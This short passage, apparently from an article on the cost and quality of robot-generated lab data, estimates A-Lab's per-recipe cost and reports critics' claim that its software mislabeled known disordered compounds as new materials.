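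The formula for robot data also works for A-Lab. If the lab cost $1 million a year to run, which is only an illustrative figure, each recipe would cost about $130. The usable fraction of the data is harder to estimate. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that A-Lab had made no new materials, and that its software had often mistaken known compounds with disordered atoms for new ones with ordered atoms. The X-ray patterns may still be useful to a model even if the labels are wrong, but someone has to correct the labels before the model can learn which recipes worked.
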